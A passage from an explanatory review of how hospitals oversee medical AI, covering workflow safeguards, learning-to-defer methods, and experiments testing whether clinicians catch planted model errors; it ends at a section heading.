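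A modest sample may be enough to compare overall accuracy but not accuracy on each condition. In 200 cases with the accuracies above and independent errors, only the clinician would be wrong in about 36 and only the model in about 16, which suggests that the model is better overall. A condition that made up a tenth of those cases would include 20 patients, with about four such errors by the clinician and two by the model, too few to decide whom to trust. The hospital may also miss shared errors, because a patient whom both the clinician and the model consider healthy may never have the test that would prove them wrong.

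The hospital has to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes. It can run the new version on the saved cases without asking clinicians to answer them again. It also needs new cases from time to time, because patients change, and clinicians' skills may change too once they get used to the model's help.

Clinicians would still need training to use the results. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends teaching them to treat a model's stated uncertainty as a clue to its reliability, not as the truth, and to compare its advice with physiology, guidelines and the particular patient. A local record would also help physicians justify a decision to a medical board. They could say, for example, that the model is right in seven out of ten disagreements like this one and that they knew of nothing that made this patient different, and the board could check that claim against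 the hospital's figures.

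## The view that safety should come from the workflow

A clinician who has to check every output, or weigh it against the model's record, needs time and attention when it appears. Supporters of a third view think a busy clinic can't count on either. They want hospitals to arrange the work so that a tired or rushed clinician is less likely to pass on the model's mistakes. That means deciding what people see and in what order, what they can do with a single click, and which cases reach a person at all.

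Some people who think safety should come from the workflow would leave the final decision to the clinician but change how the clinician reaches it. Others would let the model decide certain cases alone.

### Why not rely on the clinician?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to care the patient doesn't need. If the doctor overrides it, they must document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and they may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. Even a doctor who has spotted the error therefore has reasons to go along with it, and a course on AI won't remove those reasons.

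In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, calls final responsibility for AI a "hefty burden" that physicians are poorly prepared to carry. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises his reasons. Many clinicians know too little about AI to evaluate it, and the pace of modern care leaves them little time to try. The problem is worst in poorly funded hospitals, which can't afford specialist staff to test a model and so leave the job to clinicians.

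Duke Health's *Comment* reports that clinicians need four things for their oversight to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Teaching can supply the knowledge, but the other three depend on how the hospital organises the work.

### Shaping the clinician's decision

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) argue in *AI in the hands of imperfect users* that nearly everyone is an imperfect user of AI. Under uncertainty and time pressure, people defer to authority, stay with the default, or look for information that confirms the first answer they saw. The advice to "proceed with caution" is too broad to help physicians with a particular decision. Like Ashoo, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke have little trust in a model's explanations of its own outputs.

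Kostick-Quenet and Gerke would rather build prompts for reflection into the software. Their example is a model that estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year after a procedure. In a short checklist beside the estimate, the physician would be asked which other clinical or social factors, or which colleagues' opinions, they had consulted to support or challenge it. This is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. The hospital could also change the setting, for instance by having a review board discuss the estimate instead of one physician reading it alone. When they wrote, few researchers had tested such ideas in clinical trials.

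Their checklist is one of several safeguards a hospital might use. Suppose a model estimates that an emergency patient has a high risk of sepsis, and the alert opens a pre-filled order for antibiotics and a large volume of intravenous fluid. The patient also has heart failure, so the fluid could be dangerous.

In one workflow, the doctor enters an estimate of the risk before the software reveals the model's. The model then can't influence the doctor's first estimate, and the hospital gets the independent judgments it needs to measure overreliance and underreliance. But the doctor has to decide twice. This workflow is also a poor fit for a sepsis alert if the alert's only purpose is to draw attention to a patient nobody was worried about.

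*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the first clinician never sees the model's answer. If their answers differ, the case goes to a second clinician, whose answer is final. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, with independent errors, the clinician and the model agree on the right answer in 720 cases and disagree in 260. A second clinician who is right 80% of the time would decide 208 of those 260 correctly, bringing the total to 928 correct answers, compared with 900 for the model alone. This takes 1,260 human decisions, compared with 2,000 when one clinician decides both before and after seeing the model's answer.

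The calculation assumes that the second clinician is as accurate on disputed cases as on others, but disputed cases are probably harder. If the second clinician settled only 65% of them correctly, the total would fall to 889, and the hospital would have done better to follow the model.

One option is to withhold default orders. The alert still shows the risk of sepsis, but the order form is empty, so the doctor has to choose the fluid deliberately. With a pre-filled form, one click gives a patient with heart failure the same treatment as everyone else. But an empty form makes doing nothing the default. *Aligning incentives*, a paper on behavioural economics and AI, suggests that clinicians particularly distrust a model whose advice conflicts with doing nothing. Because delay is dangerous in sepsis, a hospital might pre-fill the antibiotics and leave only the fluid blank.

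The workflow can also require a written reason from a doctor who accepts the dangerous part of a recommendation. In the thyroid example, only disagreement creates paperwork, and the medical boards' policy has a similar slant. With this requirement, a doctor ordering the fluid might first have to name a finding other than the alert that supports giving it, and confirm that the patient's heart can tolerate the fluid.

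A hospital can log decisions and tell doctors how they turned out. It stores the model's version and output, the doctor's first and final judgments, any reason given and, later, the confirmed diagnosis. A doctor might then learn, for example, that 6 of the 40 patients whose alerts they dismissed last quarter had sepsis. This feedback comes too late to help those six patients, but without it the doctor might never find out about them. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, observes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting channels don't cover problems such as worse performance on particular groups.

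Doctors still need training in a hospital that uses all four workflow safeguards. Recording a doctor's first judgment is useful only if the doctor can make one unaided, so trainees need practice without the model. They should also learn what each prompt is for, or they will treat it as one more form to fill in. And they need enough statistics to interpret their feedback. Whether 6 missed cases in 40 dismissals is a bad result depends partly on how much harm treatment would have done to the other 34 patients.

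### Dividing the work

In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed that radiologists and models should largely stop doing the same task together. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". The result is both overreliance and underreliance. He and Topol would give each side its own job, in one of three arrangements:

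| Arrangement | What the model does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepares the background from the patient's records | Interprets the images |
| Doctor first | Drafts the report and suggests follow-up | Reads the images before the model contributes |
| Case allocation | Handles some cases alone | Handles other cases alone and shares the rest with the model |

A department could use more than one workflow. Rajpurkar imagines a trauma centre that has AI review chest X-rays first overnight but switches to the doctor-first arrangement when teaching residents.

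The first two arrangements reduce the overlap between the jobs, but the radiologist still depends on the model. If the AI leaves a previous cancer out of the background it prepares, the radiologist may interpret the scan without knowing about it. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol accept that AI must get much better at handling such context before hospitals use the AI-first arrangement widely.

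Carey reports that they favour case allocation. A model might clear the normal scans, or scans might be assigned according to the model's risk score or the complexity of the case. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* discloses that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study in Spain that tried a version of case allocation in breast screening with 31,301 women. Mammograms that the AI tool rated as low risk counted as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. This approach reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found more cancers, but it also led to more women being recalled for further tests.

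Some software already makes diagnoses without a clinician. AHRQ cites IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist rereading the images. Price wants regulators to test more medical AI as independent tools with minimal clinician oversight, partly because such tools could serve places with few specialists. After approval, experts would audit random samples of the results.

### How a model learns to defer

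Case allocation should compare the model's confidence on each case with how accurate radiologists are on cases like it. The model should keep a case on which its confidence is 70% if radiologists get such cases right only 60% of the time. A rule that the model keeps only cases with at least 90% confidence would send that case to the radiologists, because it ignores their accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system that takes the expert into account. It has a classifier, which chooses a diagnosis, and a "rejector", which decides whether to use that diagnosis or hand the case over. If every mistake is equally costly, the best rule is:

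defer when P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right on this case)

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn from past cases for which it has both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra option beside the possible diagnoses. The model divides a total score of 1 among all the options, and training adjusts its weights to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

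loss = −log(score for the correct diagnosis) − E × log(score for "defer")

E is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. The model can always reduce its loss by raising the score for the correct diagnosis. It can also do so by raising the score for "defer", but only when E is 1.

Suppose that among X-rays with a certain appearance, 70% show pneumonia and radiologists diagnose 60% correctly. The scores that minimise the average loss are in the ratio 0.7 for "pneumonia", 0.3 for "no pneumonia" and 0.6 for "defer". "Pneumonia" has the highest score, so the model makes the diagnosis itself. If radiologists were right 97% of the time, "defer" would have the highest score and the model would pass the case to them. A hospital short of radiologists can add a penalty for using their time, so that the model defers only when they are sufficiently more accurate.

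A model can also specialise in the cases an expert tends to get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's method can do this by giving less weight to cases the expert already gets right. In one test, which involved naming the object in a small photograph, a simulated expert built from real people's answers was right 95.2% of the time. The model handled about half of the photographs, got 99.2% of those right, and left the rest to the expert. Together, they were right 96.3% of the time.

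Deferral is harder to apply to patients than to photographs. Mozannar and Sontag also used chest X-rays, but again with simulated experts. A real expert may have information missing from the model's input, such as what the patient said that morning, and the model has to predict when such information would matter. The hospital also needs a record of what its clinicians decide without the model, which is another use for logged first judgments. Staff also change, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses. Google DeepMind (2023) applied deferral to real mammograms with a system called CoDoC, but only in hypothetical scenarios on stored data.

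A combined system can also be less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier that detects hate speech and offensive language in tweets. It flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. For a simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When an older method chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 44.9 points. A hospital therefore can't test its model and its staff separately and infer how a workflow that divides cases between them will treat different groups of patients.

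Dividing the work changes what clinicians have to learn. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that a model clears 640 women, one of whom has cancer. The radiologists now see 360 women with 9 cancers, so the share of their patients with cancer has risen from 1% to 2.5%. They need to know this because the level of suspicion that suited the old mix of patients may be too low for the new one. They also have to recognise patients for whom the tool was not approved. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, recommends that users read the Food and Drug Administration's labelling to learn a tool's cleared use and limits.

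### Alert fatigue, workarounds and blame

Workflow steps that shape a clinician's decision add prompts to a job that already has too many. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles of LLMs in decisions, cites findings that steps meant to make people think can worsen automation bias, partly because people who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them (alert fatigue). If a doctor sees 60 AI outputs a day and each comes with a prompt that takes 30 seconds, the prompts take half an hour.

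Supporters can reply that a hospital should reserve prompts for the most dangerous actions. Five prompts a day would take two and a half minutes. A committee could choose those actions in advance, such as stopping a blood thinner, so the doctor doesn't have to recognise the danger during a busy shift. But mistakes in outputs the committee considered harmless would still get through.

Clinicians can also work around a prompt. They may type "agree" in every box, enter a random first estimate to reveal the model's answer, or ask a chatbot on their own phone instead. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, warn that human review of AI often turns into cursory approval. A hospital can detect some of this by checking its logs for identical reasons or estimates entered within two seconds. But if managers use the logs to punish people, doctors will learn to vary the reasons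 they enter. A prompt that most staff evade is probably a bad one, and the hospital should change or remove it.

Blame is harder to assign when the model decides alone. If it clears a mammogram and misses a cancer, no radiologist made a decision that a court or medical board could examine. Seth's article *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that replacing them moves the risk to patients. The essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* disagrees with the American College of Physicians, whose position, it reports, is that AI "should not replace physician decision-making".

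Supporters of divided work answer that a physician's signature doesn't make it fair to blame the physician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who can't reliably catch the errors. Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies could certify tools for clinical use, in addition to the regulator's safety checks, and Price's audits would continue after approval.

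Audits of rare errors have to be large, though. If the invented model above screened 100,000 women, it would clear 64,000 of them, including 100 with cancer. Rereading a random 5% of the cleared scans would mean 3,200 extra readings and would include only about five of the missed cancers, which the auditors would have to spot. Certification and audits also don't settle who compensates the other 95 or so women. The Spanish researchers called for further study of the legal questions. Until legislators or courts settle them, a hospital that lets a model clear scans alone needs to agree with the developer on who is responsible for a missed cancer, and to tell patients that a radiologist might not look at their scan.

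## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Clinical oversight of a model relies on clinicians noticing at least some of its mistakes. Researchers usually test this by planting an error in the model's output, showing it to clinicians along with the rest of the case, and seeing what they decide. In recent experiments, clinicians caught anywhere from about one in six errors to more than four in five. Much of that variation probably comes from the kind of error and what clinicians had to do to find it.

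### Errors in a chatbot's advice

The trial that prompted the four-zone framework took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

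The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice, and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) retells one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The chatbot's altered answer was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, an electrical test of the muscles,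 as support, but the physicians had no such test in front of them.

A physician could have caught this error without a textbook, because the antibodies indicated a different disease and the case didn't include the test. The protocol, also called *Trust or Verify?*, required errors like this one, subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20).

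The second average understates the effect of flawed recommendations, since half of that group's cases came with good advice. If those physicians did as well as the others on their three sound cases, they must have scored about 62% on the three flawed ones, some 23 points lower than on the sound ones. The same calculation using only the final diagnosis scores, 90.5% and 76.1%, also gives about 62%. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, adds that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. Even so, physicians often got the diagnosis right when the chatbot's recommendation was flawed.

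Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, although Ashoo reads the result as evidence that it made no difference. Everyone also had access to ChatGPT, so some of the gap between the groups may exist because good advice helped one group, rather than because bad advice harmed the other.

Junior clinicians did much worse in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which they had to find the invented facts themselves. By Ashoo's account, they reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters and caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They were no better at catching errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This is a problem for anyone who wants doctors to match their checking to the stakes, because a doctor may intend to look harder at the dangerous statements and still find no more of the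 mistakes.

The two results are closer than they look. Qazi's physicians lost marks only when an error affected their answer, whereas a summary can contain an invented detail that doesn't change the diagnosis. Missing a hallucination also doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong treatment. Ashoo acknowledges that experienced doctors might do better than the junior ones.

### A simulated intensive care ward

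Clinicians caught the most errors in the most lifelike of these experiments. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 38 intensive care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock hospital room in London. The patient was a mannequin, the monitors worked, and a researcher played the nurse. Physicians examined the patient and chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Then a screen showed them the doses that an AI supposedly recommended. The researchers had made up the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, each physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

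The physicians in the study would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92%, which also counts physicians who let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion. The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Stopping those wasn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis, and physicians who saw the same patient prescribed very different amounts.

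Still, stopping 29% of safe recommendations would matter a great deal in a real ward, where dangerous recommendations should be much rarer than one in three. If 20 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as before, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones. Only about one stop in 18 would prevent anything dangerous, and staff probably wouldn't keep stopping so many safe recommendations for long.

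Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians. After an unsafe recommendation, they looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often than after a safe one. But they didn't look back more at the mannequin, the chart or the monitor, or pay more attention to the AI's explanations. Perhaps they recognised a bad dose simply because it was so far from the one they had just chosen. If so, committing to a dose beforehand helped them considerably, and a physician without a firm view of the right dose would have found a bad one much harder to recognise.

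In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse also followed a script to argue for the AI's recommendation up to three times. Only two physicians, both junior, gave in.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch than they might be in clinical practice. The doses were extreme, as Festor and colleagues concede, and the physicians were not under time pressure. The researchers had also told them that the system had done well on past data but had not yet been tested on new patients, which is more of a warning than many products carry.

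### Errors that only show up over many patients

Some errors aren't visible in any single output. If a model wrongly sorts patients into those who will respond to a drug and those who won't, each label may look reasonable, and a doctor can discover the mistake only by tracking who recovers.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI is wrong. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. Afterwards, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

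The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
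| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and they still believed the labels after seeing 60 results. In the first experiment, a group of patients who would have benefited from the drug went without it more often. In the second, physicians gave a worthless drug to most of the "high sensitivity" patients and concluded that it worked.

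Following the labels also distorted the evidence. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a typical physician would treat 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the other 30. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second, just because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared those totals would think the AI had been right. To see the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients, about 70% of whom recovered in each group. In the second experiment, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to see that the drug was useless, but those who trusted the label had few untreated "high sensitivity" patients to compare.

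In the first experiment, physicians also rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it as more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels, so a hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a model may learn little about how they use it.

Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and no one told them whether the AI had been tested, so they had good reason to go along with its labels for the first few patients. Their final ratings are harder to defend, since by then they had seen all the results. But doctors in practice also have a patient's history to go on, and they rarely see 60 outcomes in a row within minutes, which could make the error easier or harder to notice than it was in the study.

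### Bad information or automation bias?

Qazi and colleagues call their result automation bias. A sceptic could say that wrong information makes people do worse whether it comes from a chatbot, a colleague or a misprinted textbook, and that the trial shows nothing specific to machines.

Measuring the harm from wrong AI advice takes two comparison groups. One works without advice, which shows whether wrong advice does harm or merely fails to help. The other gets the same wrong advice from a person, which shows whether it does more harm when it comes from an AI. Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own, 60% after wrong advice from a colleague, and 60% after the same advice from an AI. The wrong advice would then explain the whole 15-point loss. If accuracy after the AI's advice were 50% instead, the loss would be 25 points, with 15 due to the advice being wrong and 10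 due to it coming from an AI.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether patients' respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also deliberately biased some models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. With the biased models, accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI.

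Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the accurate model, accuracy rose by 4.4 points with the heatmap and 2.9 without it. With a biased model, the heatmap should have revealed the bias, since it could highlight an old person's bone density when the question was about the lungs, but it didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. Jabbour pointed out that they had to understand both the explanation and what it implied about the model.

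Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, also included a group without AI. Among 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students were answering exam-style questions, which Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, regard as more artificial than supervised work on real cases. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without it.

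In the second comparison, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Both the radiologists and the other physicians were much less accurate on those two cases, and the supposed source made no significant difference.

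Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. As in the experiment with the invented disease, what physicians said about the AI poorly predicted whether they followed its advice.

| | Compares with no advice | Compares with the same advice from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | No | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | No |
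| Festor and colleagues | Partly: physicians chose a dose first | No |
| University of Michigan | Yes | No |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | No | Yes |

None of the six made both comparisons, so the question remains open, but the evidence so far favours the sceptic. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their experiment on internet users without saying that the labels came from an AI, and found the same pattern. The Danish physicians who estimated the risk of urinary tract infection gave an AI's prediction less weight than an equally accurate dipstick. As evidence against the sceptic, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which reused Gaube's X-rays, found that physicians were more accurate when they believed that the advice came from an AI. But the advice in that study was always correct, so it doesn't show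 that this belief would also have led them to follow wrong advice more often.

Even if clinicians are just as bad at rejecting a colleague's wrong advice, AI still warrants concern because its advice can come more often and earlier. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague. Software can show a suggestion for every patient before the physician has formed any view.

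### Who is misled, and when

Experience helps clinicians notice when the model is wrong, though how much it helps varies between experiments. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms, each shown with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82.3% of the time when it was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

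These falls reflect both the help radiologists got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they can't be compared with the 11.3 points in Jabbour's experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes the mammogram study among its main evidence on automation bias, but warns that such research comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

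*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong AI estimates barely affected experienced residents' recommendations but made junior residents' much worse. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which junior residents recommended the right next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. In cases where the patient had cancer and the AI put the risk too low, the junior residents' share fell from 92% to 48%.

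The advanced residents were less experienced than Dratsch's best radiologists, so the task probably helps explain why the wrong estimates barely affected them. They read a written description of the findings instead of interpreting an image, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Someone who understands the description can see at once that such an estimate doesn't fit. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only ten residents.

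Seniority made less difference in the intensive care simulation. Junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. If asking for a second opinion counts as catching the error, the two groups performed almost equally well. Junior doctors who can reach a senior may therefore be safer than their own judgment would suggest, but they would lose that protection on a night shift with no senior nearby.

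The physicians who treated the invented disease had between 10 and 13 years of experience on average, and the labels misled them much as they had misled internet users. None of the physicians had experience with that disease. Experience seems to protect doctors mainly by giving them their own answer to compare with the model's, so a cardiologist with 30 years of experience may be as easy to mislead about a rash as a new resident.

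In Gaube's X-ray study, physicians varied even within a specialty. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with bad advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Years of experience didn't predict who would be misled, and some physicians who were accurate overall still followed bad advice both times. But each physician saw only two cases with bad advice, so luck must account for part of the variation.

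Time pressure is less well studied. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the patches came with a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one about 7% of the time, in line with the 6% to 11% an older review found in other specialties. The time limit made these errors larger, because experts in a hurry moved further towards the AI's estimate, but it didn't make them more frequent.

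It's unclear how this finding applies to most medical decisions, because a yes-or-no diagnosis can't be slightly more wrong. A time limit on one image is also milder pressure than working on a ward where the phone keeps ringing. Hurry can't be the main explanation for the errors in Qazi's trial, because the physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

How hard an error is to check may matter more. Wrong advice led to worse readings of all eight of Gaube's X-rays, especially two where the disease lay behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs, where readers often overlook it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify. That would help explain why physicians caught most of the absurd doses in intensive care and junior clinicians missed most of the invented facts. A doctor who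 has just worked out their own dose can judge the software's at a glance, but to find an invented fact in a page of plausible text, they have to question every sentence.

### What carries over to newer models

GPT-4o is well behind the current models, and several of these experiments used advice written by researchers instead of a working model. The results are still useful because a planted-error trial measures how people respond to an error that reaches them. It can't show how often errors reach them, because the researchers decide that. A better model changes how often people see errors but may not change how they respond to them.

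Both numbers determine how many errors get through:

missed errors = number of outputs × share that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that clinicians miss

Suppose an older model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and clinicians miss 40% of its errors, so 40 get through. A newer model is wrong in 20 cases, but clinicians have come to trust it and miss 80% of its errors, so 16 get through. In this example, any model with fewer than 40 errors per 1,000 cases would lead to fewer missed errors than the older one, even if clinicians missed every one. A model with 60 errors might not, because clinicians who missed 80% of them would let 48 through.

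One reason to expect clinicians to miss a larger share of a better model's errors is that people grow complacent as a system proves reliable. Half of the recommendations in the altered version of Qazi's trial were flawed, as were a third in the intensive care study and a quarter in Gaube's X-ray study. A physician who notices one bad recommendation in such a session has reason to suspect the next. With one error in 50, a physician might work for days without seeing any. The experiments above didn't vary how often the same errors appeared, so they can't show how much rarity affects whether clinicians notice them. Repeating the experiments with a newer model wouldn't show this either if the researchers still inserted the errors themselves.

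The other reason is that the errors themselves may change. Researchers plant errors that a trained doctor ought to recognise. A strong model will seldom confuse myasthenia gravis with ALS when the antibody result is in the case. The mistakes it still makes may well be in cases that doctors also find difficult, where a reviewer is least likely to have a better answer. If mistakes in those cases also do the most harm, counting missed errors would make the newer model look safer than it is.

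Software has interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for decades, and its mistakes provide some evidence about errors that nobody planted. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians rejected most of the wrong diagnoses, even though the tool was familiar, but they accepted a quarter of them. In a tenth of the cases, the wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. ECG errors are relatively easy to catch, however, because the tracing is available and a doctor who knows how to read it can check the diagnosis within minutes.

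## Can the habit of checking be taught, and does the skill last?

Qazi's trial can't show whether training helps, because all its physicians had taken the course on AI. They scored roughly 23 points lower on cases with flawed advice than on cases with sound advice. If untrained physicians' scores had dropped 35 points, the course would have prevented about a third of the drop. If their scores had dropped 23 points, the course would have had no effect, and if they had dropped 15, it would have made the drop larger, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the chatbot.

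The trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined the narrower question of whether physicians with AI training were still vulnerable to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates a finding as at most a "signal" when the trial behind it lacks a necessary comparison group.

As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have compared trained and untrained clinicians on how many of a model's errors they catch. The evidence on teaching comes from experiments that measured similar outcomes, often with students or paid online workers rather than doctors.

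### Lectures on a model's limitations

The simplest kind of teaching is a talk about what AI gets wrong. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students such a talk and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 less accurate and 94 stayed the same. The weakest students improved most, though they also had the most room to improve.

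Afterwards, the students rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had improved and those whose accuracy had worsened both gave higher ratings than those who hadn't changed. They knew the chatbot had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. A simpler explanation is that a student who doesn't know the diagnosis can't tell whether a new ranking is closer to it, and a lecture on hallucinations doesn't supply that knowledge. Every student heard the lecture, so this study can't show what it contributed.

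The effect of a lecture may also fade once people start using the software. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites a study in which telling people a model's accuracy affected how much they trusted it, but the effect shrank quickly once they had watched it work. A clinician using a good model mostly sees a long run of correct answers.

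### Practice with an aid that fails

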